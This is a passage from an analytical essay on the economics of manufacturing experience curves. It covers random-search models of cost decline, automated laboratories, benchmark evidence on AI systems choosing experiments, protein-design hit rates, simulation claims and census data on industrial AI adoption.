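The econometric study of car batteries, by contrast, attributed 35.5% of their cost decline to battery makers' learning by doing. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of learning by doing. Ziegler and colleagues include only changes from routine production that needed neither an experimental line nor a pause in full-scale operations, and in practice they counted only better yields. They say this narrow definition helps explain their small number. The econometric study includes whatever lowers a company's costs as its own output grows, after allowing for plant size and industry-wide progress. That would include a year of engineering work on a pilot line prompted by a car maker's large order, which Ziegler and colleagues would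 call research. The econometric study controlled for each company's innovation, but such controls probably miss much of the process engineering that companies never patent or report.

The assignments also exclude from learning by doing some savings that may partly belong there. About 6% of the decline came from lower factory costs at a fixed plant size. These costs include labour, where practice would be expected to help, but Ziegler and colleagues lacked the data to separate them and put the savings under "other". They credited denser electrode packing to research, though they say better production processes probably contributed.

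The two studies also looked at different stages of the industry. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that 99% of finished cells passed the final checks in the late 1990s, and slightly more in the early 2010s. Comparing two dates when yields were already that high leaves out most of what a company learns while starting a plant. The car-battery study covers 2013 to 2020, when companies were opening large factories for a new product, including the Nevada plant that at first scrapped most of its output. The balance may also shift over time, as it did for solar panels, where research became less important relative to scale after 2001.

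A cost breakdown identifies which changes to the product and the factory lowered costs, while an instrument based on subsidies estimates how much more expensive batteries would have been if companies had made fewer of them. Research and production volume can both explain a large share of the decline, because sales pay for research. If half of the battery research was private and depended on sales, as Kavlak and colleagues assumed for solar, then market growth accounts for 59% of the decline in cell costs (27% through research, 30% through scale and 2% through learning by doing).

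The 2% therefore does not mean that battery costs would have fallen almost as fast without the growth in sales. The 35.5% includes both what factories learned by making batteries and an unknown amount of engineering that companies paid for because they expected to sell more. Cheaper research could most easily supply that engineering.

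## Why repeated trials lower costs by a power law

People who find a cheaper way to make a battery cell, in a laboratory or on a production line, have usually tried several ways that didn't work. Economists and physicists have modelled cost reduction as a series of such trials, and their models produce the experience curve without assuming that output lowers cost. We can use these models to study the effect of AI by changing the number or quality of trials and working out how the curve changes.

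### Keeping the best of many random trials

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, argued that existing theories of the experience curve either did not fit the evidence or assumed what they were meant to explain. He proposed that manufacturers search at random among a fixed set of possible methods.

Suppose one step in a factory costs $100, and workers now and then try another way of doing it. Each new method costs a random amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The factory adopts the method if it is cheaper than the current one and otherwise drops it. After one trial the step costs $50 on average. Three trials split the range from $0 to $100 into four gaps of equal average length, so the cheapest of the three costs $25 on average. After t trials,

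average cost = $100 / (t + 1)

Once t is large, doubling the number of trials halves the cost. That is an experience curve with an exponent of 1.

Costs fall by a power law because each success lowers the cost but makes the next success rarer. When the step costs $50, half of all new methods would be an improvement, but when it costs $1, only one in a hundred would. Each success halves the cost on average, and halving the cost doubles the average wait for the next success.

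Real factories improve more slowly, presumably because very cheap methods are rarer than in the example. Suppose the chance that a trial finds a method costing less than c is proportional to c^γ, where a larger γ means that cheap methods are rarer. After t trials, the best cost so far is roughly the one that a single trial in t would beat, so t × c^γ stays about constant. Therefore

cost ∝ t^(−1/γ)

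and the experience exponent is 1/γ. A learning rate of 20% requires a γ of about 3.1. Each halving of cost then makes the next improvement almost nine times as hard to find.

Jones (2022) proved a general version of this argument in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. After t independent draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/t. The distribution affects only how much better the new best is, and a power law requires a distribution with a particular shape. If methods instead become exponentially rarer as their productivity rises, the productivity of the best one grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from 1,000 trials to 2,000 would then cut cost by 9%, and going from one million to two million by 5%. So random search alone doesn't guarantee a constant learning rate.

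These curves relate cost to trials, and they become Wright's law only if the number of trials keeps pace with output. In Muth's model, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), shop-floor staff do the searching as they gain experience, so more production would bring more trials. But McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* that the number of trials is hard to measure. Cumulative output is the usual proxy, and research spending or time might serve as well. A manufacturer that could run useful trials without making units would still move down the same curve.

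### Parts that have to change together

In Muth's model, a factory changes one thing at a time. But in most products, a change to one part forces changes to others. For example, a new battery cathode may need a different electrolyte and coating speed. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (2000), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, simulated a production process with many interacting steps and could match real experience curves by choosing suitable settings. McNerney and colleagues simplified that model enough to solve it mathematically.

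In their version, a product has n parts, and changing any one of them also changes the cost of d − 1 others. An engineer picks a part at random and draws new random costs for all d parts in the group. If the group's new total is lower, the engineer keeps all the changes, and otherwise rejects them all. A saving on one part is therefore lost if the combined cost of the others rises by as much or more.

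With equally likely costs (γ = 1), the chance that d new costs add up to less than the present total is proportional to that total raised to the power d. Halving the cost makes the next success 2^d times as rare, so each further halving takes 2^d times as many trials. In general the exponent is

b = 1 / (γ × d)

| Parts that change together (d) | Increase in trials needed to halve cost | Learning rate when γ = 1 |
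|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 4 | 16 times | 16% |
| 6 | 64 times | 11% |

With three linked parts, the model gives Wright's cube root. The match is a coincidence rather than evidence for the model, because nobody has measured γ independently and a suitable value of γ would fit any learning rate.

The total number of parts, n, doesn't affect the long-run slope. A product with more parts takes longer to reach the power law, but its cost then falls by the same percentage with each doubling of trials.

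The links between parts are rarely uniform. If most parts of a machine belong to groups of two, but one part can change only along with three others, the rest keep getting cheaper until that part makes up most of the cost. The learning rate then settles at 16%, the rate for groups of four. In simulations with a single bottleneck, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. With several equally bad bottlenecks, the decline was smoother.

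### Learning the right settings

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, modelled learning as finding out the right settings. For example, the manager of a production line doesn't know which speed is best on average, and the best speed on any particular day differs from that average because materials vary and people are off sick. After each production run, the manager sees what speed would have been best that day and revises the estimate of the average.

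Let σ_θ² be the manager's initial uncertainty about the best average setting and σ_w² the variance of the daily disturbances. After τ runs, the remaining uncertainty is

x = (σ_w² × σ_θ²) / (σ_w² + τ × σ_θ²)

If the activity has N separate tasks, each with its own unknown setting, expected efficiency is

A × (1 − x − σ_w²)^N

where A is the efficiency with every setting exactly right. Mistakes multiply, so activities with many tasks have more to gain from learning.

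Suppose N is 10, both variances are 0.05, and cost is inversely proportional to efficiency. A product that costs $100 at the start would cost $76 after one run, $66 after three, $62 after seven and $60 after fifteen. Each step cuts cost by roughly half the percentage of the one before, and cost never falls below $58. Near that floor, the manager knows the best average settings but still loses efficiency to daily disturbances that nobody can foresee. The curve has this floor even though the model leaves out materials and energy.

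Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted the model to about 3,100 operations by doctors who were new to coronary angioplasty, a procedure that widens narrowed heart arteries. The doctors' success rates kept improving for longer than the basic model allowed, and it explained only about 31% of the variation. A version that combined a simple task with a complex one fitted much better. Learning that eventually runs out can therefore continue for a long time, which makes it hard to distinguish from a power law in a short record. Thompson nevertheless finds reason in the empirical literature to doubt that passive learning is unbounded.

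Jovanovic and Nyarko argue that nobody can tell a manager all the right settings in advance, because a manual can explain some features of a technology but others depend on the particular raw materials, workspace and product specifications. An AI system could know everything in the manual on the first day, but it would still have to learn the local settings from data about that factory.

### Getting more from each trial

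McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better than random trial and error, but they don't work out by how much. The calculations below are inferences from the published models, and nobody has tested them on a factory that uses AI.

Suppose an AI system gets k times as much out of every unit produced. In Muth's terms, each unit now prompts k trials where it used to prompt one. After Z units the factory has done the equivalent of kZ trials, so

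cost = A × (kZ)^(−b) = k^(−b) × A × Z^(−b)

As in the earlier example where producers learned twice as much from each unit, this lowers the curve without changing its slope. With b = 0.32, a tenfold gain (k = 10) multiplies cost by 0.48, a hundredfold gain by 0.23 and a thousandfold gain by 0.11. Each tenfold gain lowers cost as much as 3.3 doublings of cumulative output, which take between six and seven years for a product whose cumulative output doubles every two years.

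If k rises to 10 today, only new units provide the extra learning. The $100 product then costs about $46 after the next doubling, instead of $80. That doubling cuts cost by 54%, the next by 28% and the one after by 23%, and later cuts approach the old 20%. Costs could fall sooner if old production records contain lessons that nobody has drawn from them.

In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, the same advantage fades. If the manager of the ten-task factory learned ten times as much from each run, the product would cost $61 after one run instead of $76. After fifteen runs the gap would be less than $2, because the cost approaches $58 either way.

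To get below $58, the factory would have to reduce the daily disturbances or predict them. If sensors and software could predict half of their variance before each run, and the manager adjusted the settings to match, the lowest cost would be about $45. A factory might lower its costs more through this kind of control than through faster learning, especially if it has made the same product for years and has little left to learn about which settings work best on average.

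### Proposing better trials

An AI system might also choose which methods to try. Suppose it screens out the worst 90% of random candidates without error. In the $100 example, the remaining methods cost between $0 and $10, so each trial is worth ten unscreened ones. This has the same effect as k = 10, and at an exponent of 0.32 it multiplies cost by 0.48 once. The lowest cost found still falls at the old rate as trials accumulate, so better candidates don't necessarily make the slope steeper.

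The slope steepens only if the AI system's advantage keeps growing as improvements get rarer. Random search in the $100 example finds a method costing less than $1 once in 100 trials and one costing less than a cent once in 10,000. An AI system that halved γ would find the $1 method once in 10 trials, ten times as often as random search, and the one-cent method once in 100, a hundred times as often. The exponent would double, and a learning rate of 20% would become 36%.

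A steadily rising k would have the same effect. Raising the learning rate from 20% to 30% requires k to grow by about half with each doubling of output, reaching 63 times its starting value after ten doublings. AI systems that keep improving might raise k that fast for some years. Once they stopped improving, each later doubling would again cut cost by 20%.

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, drew a similar distinction between applied research, which searches within a given distribution, and basic research, which shifts that distribution. When effort on both is constant, progress in basic knowledge sets the pace of technological change, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind. For AI, this suggests that running more trials helps practice catch up with basic knowledge, but a lasting change in the pace of progress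 needs a continuing supply of new ideas to try.

More recent economic models describe AI as a way of ranking candidates. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models an innovator who tests candidates in order of their predicted chance of success, and stops at the first success or when the remaining candidates are too unlikely to succeed to justify the cost of a test. Suppose a factory has a long list of ideas that each have a 2% chance of success. Testing ten of them gives an 18% chance of at least one success. If a better predictive model identifies ten ideas with a 10% chance each, testing those gives a 65% chance.

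Agrawal and colleagues expect better predictions to raise the chances of success at the top of the list and lower most of those further down. The gains therefore come early, which looks more like a one-time drop in costs than a steeper slope unless the predictions keep improving. They also warn that the gains may not appear without large investments in testing capacity, which in a factory may mean hours on the production line. In *AI in Science* (2026), the same economists expect benefits to differ between fields with plenty of data, such as biology, and those without. Manufacturing probably has the same divide, since a chip plant collects far more data than a small foundry.

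### Refining the current best

So far every candidate has been independent of the method already in use. Engineers more often modify that method, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that this could change their results.

If every trial in the $100 example were a random improvement on the current method, cost would halve on average with each trial, and ten trials would bring it down to about 10 cents. Cost would then fall exponentially with the number of trials, which is faster than any power law. *Pure adaptive search in Monte Carlo optimization* (1989) describes a mathematical version of this idea, a search that always draws from the region at least as good as its best point so far. For a well-behaved class of problems, the number of steps this search needs grows at most in proportion to the number of variables, while for random search it grows exponentially. But such a search has to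 know which candidates are better before trying them, and trials are normally how we find that out. An AI system with a very accurate simulation of a process might come close to this kind of search. Without such a simulation, it would still have to guess and run trials, though its guesses would be better than random ones.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence from real searches, covering 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconducting materials, data science competitions and Formula 1 racing. If attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, a thousand attempts would produce only about seven records. If each attempt had a constant chance of beating the best, records would grow in proportion to attempts. In all nine fields, the number of records fell between these two predictions. Yin and Wang reproduced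 this pattern with a model in which some attempts are wholly new designs and others refine the current best one component at a time.

They also found that, in a series of programming contests, phases in which everyone could see the leading solution produced about 2.3 times as many records as phases in which solutions were hidden.

This evidence counts against Muth's assumption that trials are independent, but it doesn't establish a steeper experience curve. None of the nine datasets measures manufacturing cost, and a count of records doesn't measure how large each improvement was. If refinements get smaller as they accumulate, cost could still follow an ordinary power law. The historical curves also already include some refinement by engineers. AI would change the slope only if it refined designs better than engineers do, by a growing margin.

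### Splitting a design into independent parts

In McNerney and colleagues' formula, the most direct way to steepen the slope is to reduce the number of parts that must change together. Going from three linked parts to two raises the learning rate from 21% to 29%, without any further advantage in the search. They suggest that designers could speed up long-run improvement this way. An AI system might help by finding standard connections between parts, so that an engineer could replace one part without redoing the others. It would have to do this for the worst bottleneck, because separating parts that already improve quickly would not change the long-run slope.

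Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether technologies with fewer interactions improve faster. They counted how often six words that suggest conflicts between parts, such as "prevent" and "overcome", appeared in the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies. The technologies improved by 3% to 65% a year, and those whose patents used the words less often tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56.

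That correlation, which relies on a crude measure, accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement rates. The rates are also yearly, so they depend on both the exponent and the growth of output, and a fast-growing industry would show rapid improvement even with an ordinary exponent. The result supports the general idea that interactions slow progress, but only weakly supports the exact formula.

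Physics may also limit how far designers can separate parts. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with high-power machines. Chip designers can isolate components because each carries a tiny signal. In an aircraft, high power creates side effects such as heat, and weight limits force single parts to do several jobs. Aircraft patents had the highest count of conflict words in the study. The technologies with the most to gain from independent parts may therefore be the hardest to redesign, regardless of the designer's skill.

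A factory also loses some of its expertise when it redesigns a product. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a producer who temporarily loses expertise by switching to a better technology. The loss grows with the size of the leap, which can make it rational never to switch. Suppose a product with three linked parts costs $100, and a version with two linked parts costs $200 at first. If both then double their trials at the same pace, their costs meet at $25 after six doublings. The new product's early doublings come quickly because they take few units, but the manufacturer still has to find customers or investors who will pay for those expensive units.

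## Learning before production: simulation, laboratories and AI

If a manufacturer did part of its learning before production began, which economists call learning before doing, it would have fewer expensive early units to sell. The 13 technologies that improved before anyone sold them show that this is possible, but a company that wants to rely on it has to know when results from a laboratory or a computer will hold in a factory.

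### Chemical drugs and biotechnology

Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, studied 23 projects in which drug companies worked out how to manufacture a medicine. Some were conventional chemicals and others were biotechnology products, which are made using living cells. Developers could experiment on small quantities in a laboratory or wait and learn in the plant that would eventually make the drug.

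For the chemical drugs, Pisano found that projects with more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished sooner. Chemists had strong theory and long practical experience, so they could use results from a flask to predict much of what would happen in a large reactor. For the biotechnology drugs, more laboratory work did not seem to shorten development. People in the industry often called that kind of manufacturing an art, and a cell culture that grew well in a small vessel could behave differently in a large tank in ways nobody could predict.

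The evidence for this contrast is limited. The study covered 23 projects in two groups, so the smaller group had at most 11. In a group of 11, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to pass the usual test of significance. Laboratory work could have helped biotechnology projects moderately without producing a significant correlation. Companies also chose how much laboratory work to do, and they may have done more when they expected trouble. Pisano measured how long development took, so the study doesn't show how much cheaper the drugs became.

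The explanation still seems right to me because it fits the losses chip makers had when they moved a process from development to the factory. Small experiments can replace learning from production only to the extent that someone can predict how the full-sized process will differ.

AI could therefore help in two ways. Where theory is already strong, it could do more laboratory work, faster. Where theory is weak, it might supply the missing predictions, making biotechnology more like chemistry. The second would matter more, because it would extend learning before production to products for which early experiments have been a poor guide.

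### How an automated laboratory works

An automated laboratory repeats four steps. Software proposes an experiment, such as a recipe for a battery electrode. Robots make the sample, and instruments measure it. The software then updates its model of how recipes affect results and proposes the next experiment.

The model gives a prediction for every untested recipe and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. One common rule scores each recipe as

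score = predicted result + κ × uncertainty

and tests the recipe with the highest score. The number κ sets how much the laboratory values exploring. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 80% for recipe A, give or take 1 point, and 78% for recipe B, give or take 6. With κ = 1, A scores 81 and B scores 84, so the laboratory tests B even though A looks better. B might turn out to be much better than A, and its result will also teach the model more.

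If one recipe fails, the model also lowers its predictions for similar recipes. In Muth's random search, a failed trial gives no information about the next one, so a loop that updates the model after each trial should need fewer trials to reach the same result. Such a loop is a practical way to raise k, the amount a factory gets out of each trial.

In an early success, *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues looked for ways to charge a battery cell in ten minutes without wearing it out quickly. Testing a cell until it fails takes weeks, so they trained a model to predict a cell's lifetime from its early charging cycles, and used a second algorithm to choose which of 224 candidate charging schedules to test next. They found long-lasting schedules in 16 days, while testing every candidate to failure would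 have taken more than 500 days.

Much of that time saving came from ending each test early, which requires a company to already have records of many cells that ran until they failed. The cells were also a commercial product, so the results didn't have to carry over from laboratory cells to factory-made ones. The experiment made the search for a charging schedule about thirty times faster, but it didn't aim to make the cells cheaper to build.

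The loop's speed depends on all four steps. A laboratory that runs 30 experiments one after another, with two days of planning and five days of making and measuring for each, needs 210 days. If software makes planning instant, the total falls to 150 days. If the software also chooses experiments well enough that only 15 are needed, the total falls to 75. Faster planning can save at most 60 days, while better choices can keep saving time until very few experiments are left. Some tests also cannot be shortened, which further limits the loop's speed.

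Buying more machines is an imperfect substitute. Ten machines could run the 30 experiments in three batches and finish in three weeks, but the laboratory could use earlier results to choose new experiments only twice.

### Choosing better experiments

The best measurement so far of how well AI systems choose experiments comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI systems eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

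Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same budget and assistant. They compared each AI system with the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the AI system needed 20, its multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This multiplier is close to a direct measurement of k from the previous section. If a factory learned 2.3 times as much from every unit it made, a product with a 20% learning rate would be about 23% cheaper than on its old curve. The uncertainty in the multiplier alone means the saving could be between 4% and 38%.

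The experiments had two advantages, however, that an engineer testing whether a new coating lasts does not have. They were computational, and a training run on a processor is the very thing an AI researcher wants to improve, so there was no gap between the experiment and the product. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that were easy to check, where scoring had little noise and typically took less than ten minutes.

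They tested how much one of these conveniences mattered by withholding the scoring method on four of the problems, so the AI systems had to work out for themselves how to judge progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the AI system because the human baseline still came from experts who had the scoring method. But factories often lack a clear score, since a change that raises yield today may cause failures a year later.

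The AI systems were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This habit would be costly in a chip plant, where random variation hides the effect of many changes. If engineers try 20 changes that do nothing and keep each one that beats the old process in a single comparison, they will keep about ten, and each will have taken time and perhaps equipment.

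Reaching the expert's level sooner is also different from achieving a better final result. Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores as well, ignoring how much computing each attempt used. The leading models' scores had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The search models would predict roughly this, since in them a large gain in efficiency produces a much smaller gain in the result.

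Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, as did 92% of the human experts' submissions. Recombining known methods was evidently enough to win in 40 hours. Much factory improvement is probably similar, so I wouldn't count the lack of invention heavily against AI in manufacturing. It would count for more against a claim that AI will keep steepening the experience curve.

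Thinking can also replace an experiment if it predicts the result well enough. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier ones from the same attempt, and asking them to predict each score. They compared the models' forecasts with the simplest guess, that the score won't change, and with the best possible forecast, which is still imperfect because repeating an experiment gives slightly different scores. The best models had closed about half the gap between the two. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

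The value of such predictions depends on how the cost of an experiment compares with the cost of the person who designs it. In *TasteVal*, an average attempt by an expert cost $9,123, while the processor time in a full 40-hour budget costs $100. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, and almost all of the saving came from replacing the experts' labor.

Now suppose the same 40 hours were on a piece of factory equipment that costs $2,500 an hour. If both attempts ran the full 40 hours, the expert's would cost about $109,000 and the AI system's about $100,000, so cheaper experiment design alone would save 8%. If the AI system needed only 1/2.3 of the machine time, its attempt would cost about $44,000, or 60% less than the expert's. So in a factory, choosing better experiments should matter far more than designing them with cheaper labour.

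### Protein design and the tests it still needs

Biology is a better test of whether AI can supply missing theory, because someone has to make and measure each design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done with specialised models trained on biological data.

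The laboratory results appear in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and picked the candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

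In a second, less ambitious round, the designers rewrote parts of the sequences of antibodies and related proteins that already worked. For six small antibodies, 128 of 182 rewritten versions (70%) bound to the target. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. The results of changing something that already works are much easier to predict than those of designing something new, which is the distinction Yin and Wang drew between refining the current best and starting afresh.

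Specialised models do better on new designs. 凤凰网 cites a rate of 19% from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a well-known design model. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target binders* (2026) reports that the research institute Biohub reached between 36% and 88% with its own models. Biohub's rate was 15–29% for formats derived from antibodies. These figures come from different targets and laboratories, so the ranking is only approximate.

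The hit rate determines how many physical trials a laboratory needs. If each design succeeds independently with probability p, the laboratory must test 1/p designs on average to find one that works, and ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Designs | Hit rate | Average tests per success | Tests for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins, GPT-6.2 with specialised models | 10.9% | 9 | 26 |
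| New small proteins, RFdiffusion's original paper | 19% | 5 | 15 |
| New small proteins, Biohub, lowest rate | 36% | 3 | 7 |
| New small proteins, Biohub, highest rate | 88% | 1.1 | 2 |
| Rewritten small antibodies, OpenAI | 70% | 1.4 | 3 |

The fourth row involves less than a tenth of the laboratory work in the first. Little more can be removed, because the last test is needed to show whether the protein binds at all. Developers of specialised models also still run such tests. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen*, which presents another model for designing binders, describes extensive experiments.

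OpenAI also has a result from computation alone. On MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from its newest internal model met the criteria for both accuracy and overall shape, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The general model is ahead on that evidence, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. Nobody had yet made the MotifBench proteins, and a program can't confirm that their predicted shapes are correct.

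Protein designers are much less limited than the biologists Pisano described, who had little choice but to try things in the final setting. But binding to a target is an early step. A drug maker must still find out whether cells will produce the protein in quantity and whether it stays stable, which are the manufacturing problems that Pisano's biotechnology companies struggled with. Better design would reduce the cost of these problems mainly by letting the company choose, among several proteins that bind, the one that is easiest to make.

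### Does simulation collapse the learning curve?

Some business writers expect much more. Rosenthal and Zuckerman (2025) argue in the *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Destroys the Old Learning Curve* that Wright's law assumes experience follows production and that AI reverses the order. They say a company can simulate its operations millions of times before it ships anything, so experience grows almost instantly at no real cost. They write that the learning curve does not only steepen but "collapses."

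The claim becomes testable if we write down what a simulated unit is worth. Say a company has made Z real units and S simulated ones, and each simulated unit teaches as much as a fraction f of a real one. Then

cost = A × (Z + f × S)^(−b)

Suppose producers of the $100 product, which has a 20% learning rate, have made 1,000 units and now simulate a million more. If they learn as much from a simulated unit as from a real one (f = 1), cost drops to $11, and "collapses" is a fair description. If f is one hundredth, cost drops to $46. At one thousandth it drops to $80, and at one hundred-thousandth it drops by less than a dollar. Running more simulations costs little, so the argument depends almost entirely on f.

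With f at one hundredth, the formula gives the company the equivalent of 11,000 units of experience when it has made only 1,000, so the next 1,000 real units cut cost by about 3% instead of 20%. After three doublings of real output the product costs $39, against $51 without the simulations, and after ten doublings the two costs are almost equal at about $11. One round of simulation brings forward savings that production would have delivered later. For the advantage to last, the company has to keep learning something new from simulation as production grows.

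That gets harder, because simulated runs can reveal only the problems that the simulation contains. If every part in the model arrives within tolerance, even a million runs will never reveal the kind of ill-fitting parts that caused much of the rework at Boeing's bomber plant. Real records have this limit too. Many new defects appeared in the car plant's third model despite 30 weeks of records from similar cars.

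A company can improve its simulation by comparing it with real production and correcting the differences. These corrections make f larger over time, but they depend on production experience, as workers' learning does. A company that has run one plant for years could then simulate a second fairly well, but a company with a new kind of product would have little production data for correcting its simulation.

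Rosenthal and Zuckerman take their examples, such as warehouse space, delivery routes and capacity, from supply chains, where their case is strongest. A planner who knows the distances, the vehicles and past orders can estimate fairly accurately what a different route would have cost. These problems resemble the development of chemical drugs that Pisano studied, where theory was good enough for learning before doing. Savings on warehouses and transport are real, but they do not lower the cost of making the product.

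The protein results give a rough idea of f in a field where computers have become very good. Biohub's designs had passed all its model-based checks, yet between 12% and 64% of the small proteins failed in the laboratory. Among the GPT-6.2 designs, 89% failed. Simulation had replaced most physical trials, since a laboratory could find a success after a handful of tests, but some trials were still needed even for the narrow question of whether two molecules stick together.

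The claim is directionally right for some problems but far too strong as a general statement about manufacturing. If it were true of a product, the first units would cost about what the thousandth used to, and the experience curve would be nearly flat from the start. I don't know of a manufactured product for which simulation has had this effect.

### What happened in American factories

Data on AI in ordinary factories suggest the opposite, at least at first. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed survey questions with the US Census Bureau and linked the answers to records of tens of thousands of manufacturers. They asked plant managers about tools such as machine vision and AI-controlled robots, and about AI use in tasks such as scheduling, quality control and maintenance, then combined the answers into an index of each plant's AI use.

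*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants, 22.8% reported using any AI, and few used much. Managers most often named cost as the obstacle.

Plants that used more AI were slightly less productive. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after the researchers controlled for size, age, equipment, management and other software. For the $100 product, ordinary learning makes up a loss of that size in about six weeks.

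The researchers worried that good plants might adopt AI sooner, which would hide some of the harm. Their instrument for AI use was whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. With this instrument, they estimated that one standard deviation more AI use lowered productivity by about 44%. An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues gave the same estimate as "over 60 percentage points", but a drop of 0.59 on a logarithmic scale is a loss of 44%, the figure in the later version.

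I would not rely on that number. McElheran and colleagues say that it applies to plants on the margin of adopting AI, which the April draft puts at about 3% of the sample, and not to companies that were ready for it. The estimate also rests on a small difference in AI use, since plants whose managers reported no lack of expertise used only about 8% more of it. If that means 0.08 of a standard deviation, the two groups' productivity differed by only about 5%, and the method divides that difference by 0.08. It would also magnify any other small difference between the groups about twelve times.

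One check makes a hidden difference less likely. In workshops that make one-off products, and in companies with a single plant, the manager's answer didn't predict how much AI the plant used. It should therefore have had no relation to productivity there either, and it had none. Still, with estimates this large, I would trust the sign more than the size. A comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 also found a loss, of around 2%.

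The reasons for the losses are more useful than their size. Plants with more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests they were rearranging production. The losses fell mainly on older plants, many of which had dropped practices that had worked. Fewer ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew production targets. In the December 2025 version, McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' losses to giving up such practices, up from about a third in the April draft.

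Those practices closely resemble the whiteboards at the car plant. An older plant that replaces them with software may lose its means of learning from production. McElheran and colleagues also point out that an algorithm controlling a production line has to try settings that may be worse than the current ones, and the plant loses output during those trials. Simulated trials would avoid that loss, but only if the simulation is good enough to trust.

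For some firms, the losses were temporary. Among firms that survived, those using AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years. In younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. McElheran and colleagues call this dip followed by a rise a J-curve. The later figures leave out firms that closed, so they overstate the average gain if AI helped drive some firms out of business. Plants that made few products in large volumes had a smaller dip, plausibly because they give an algorithm more repetitions of the same task.

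These figures are a fair objection to the idea that experience becomes free once a company installs AI, but they don't show what current systems will do. The survey came before the release of generative AI tools in late 2022. Most of the software in it recognised images or made forecasts, and none of it could plan a series of experiments as Opus 5.5 did. Newer systems might also reduce the dip if companies choose to use them that way, for example to help a plant write down what its workers know before it changes their jobs.

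Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the factory study, said in February that an AI-driven take-off in productivity was now visible. He pointed to revised figures showing that the United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025 while its economy kept growing. Another economist, Torsten Slok, saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. Growth with few new jobs means more output per worker, but most American workers are in services, so we can't tell from either set of figures whether factories are making things more cheaply.

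## Delays and cost floors

Even if a manufacturer could learn from an AI system exactly how to make its product for less, someone would still have to install the equipment, run the process and check that the product lasts. The manufacturer would also still have to buy the materials in the product.

### Building plants and opening mines

Some of the best records of construction times cover chip factories, or fabs. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) includes data on about 635 new fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

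Those figures leave out permits and design. Semiconductor Digest reports that the whole process takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, and took about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. AI might help slower builders catch up by speeding up design work and permit applications. But even in Japan, construction alone takes more than a year and a half on average.

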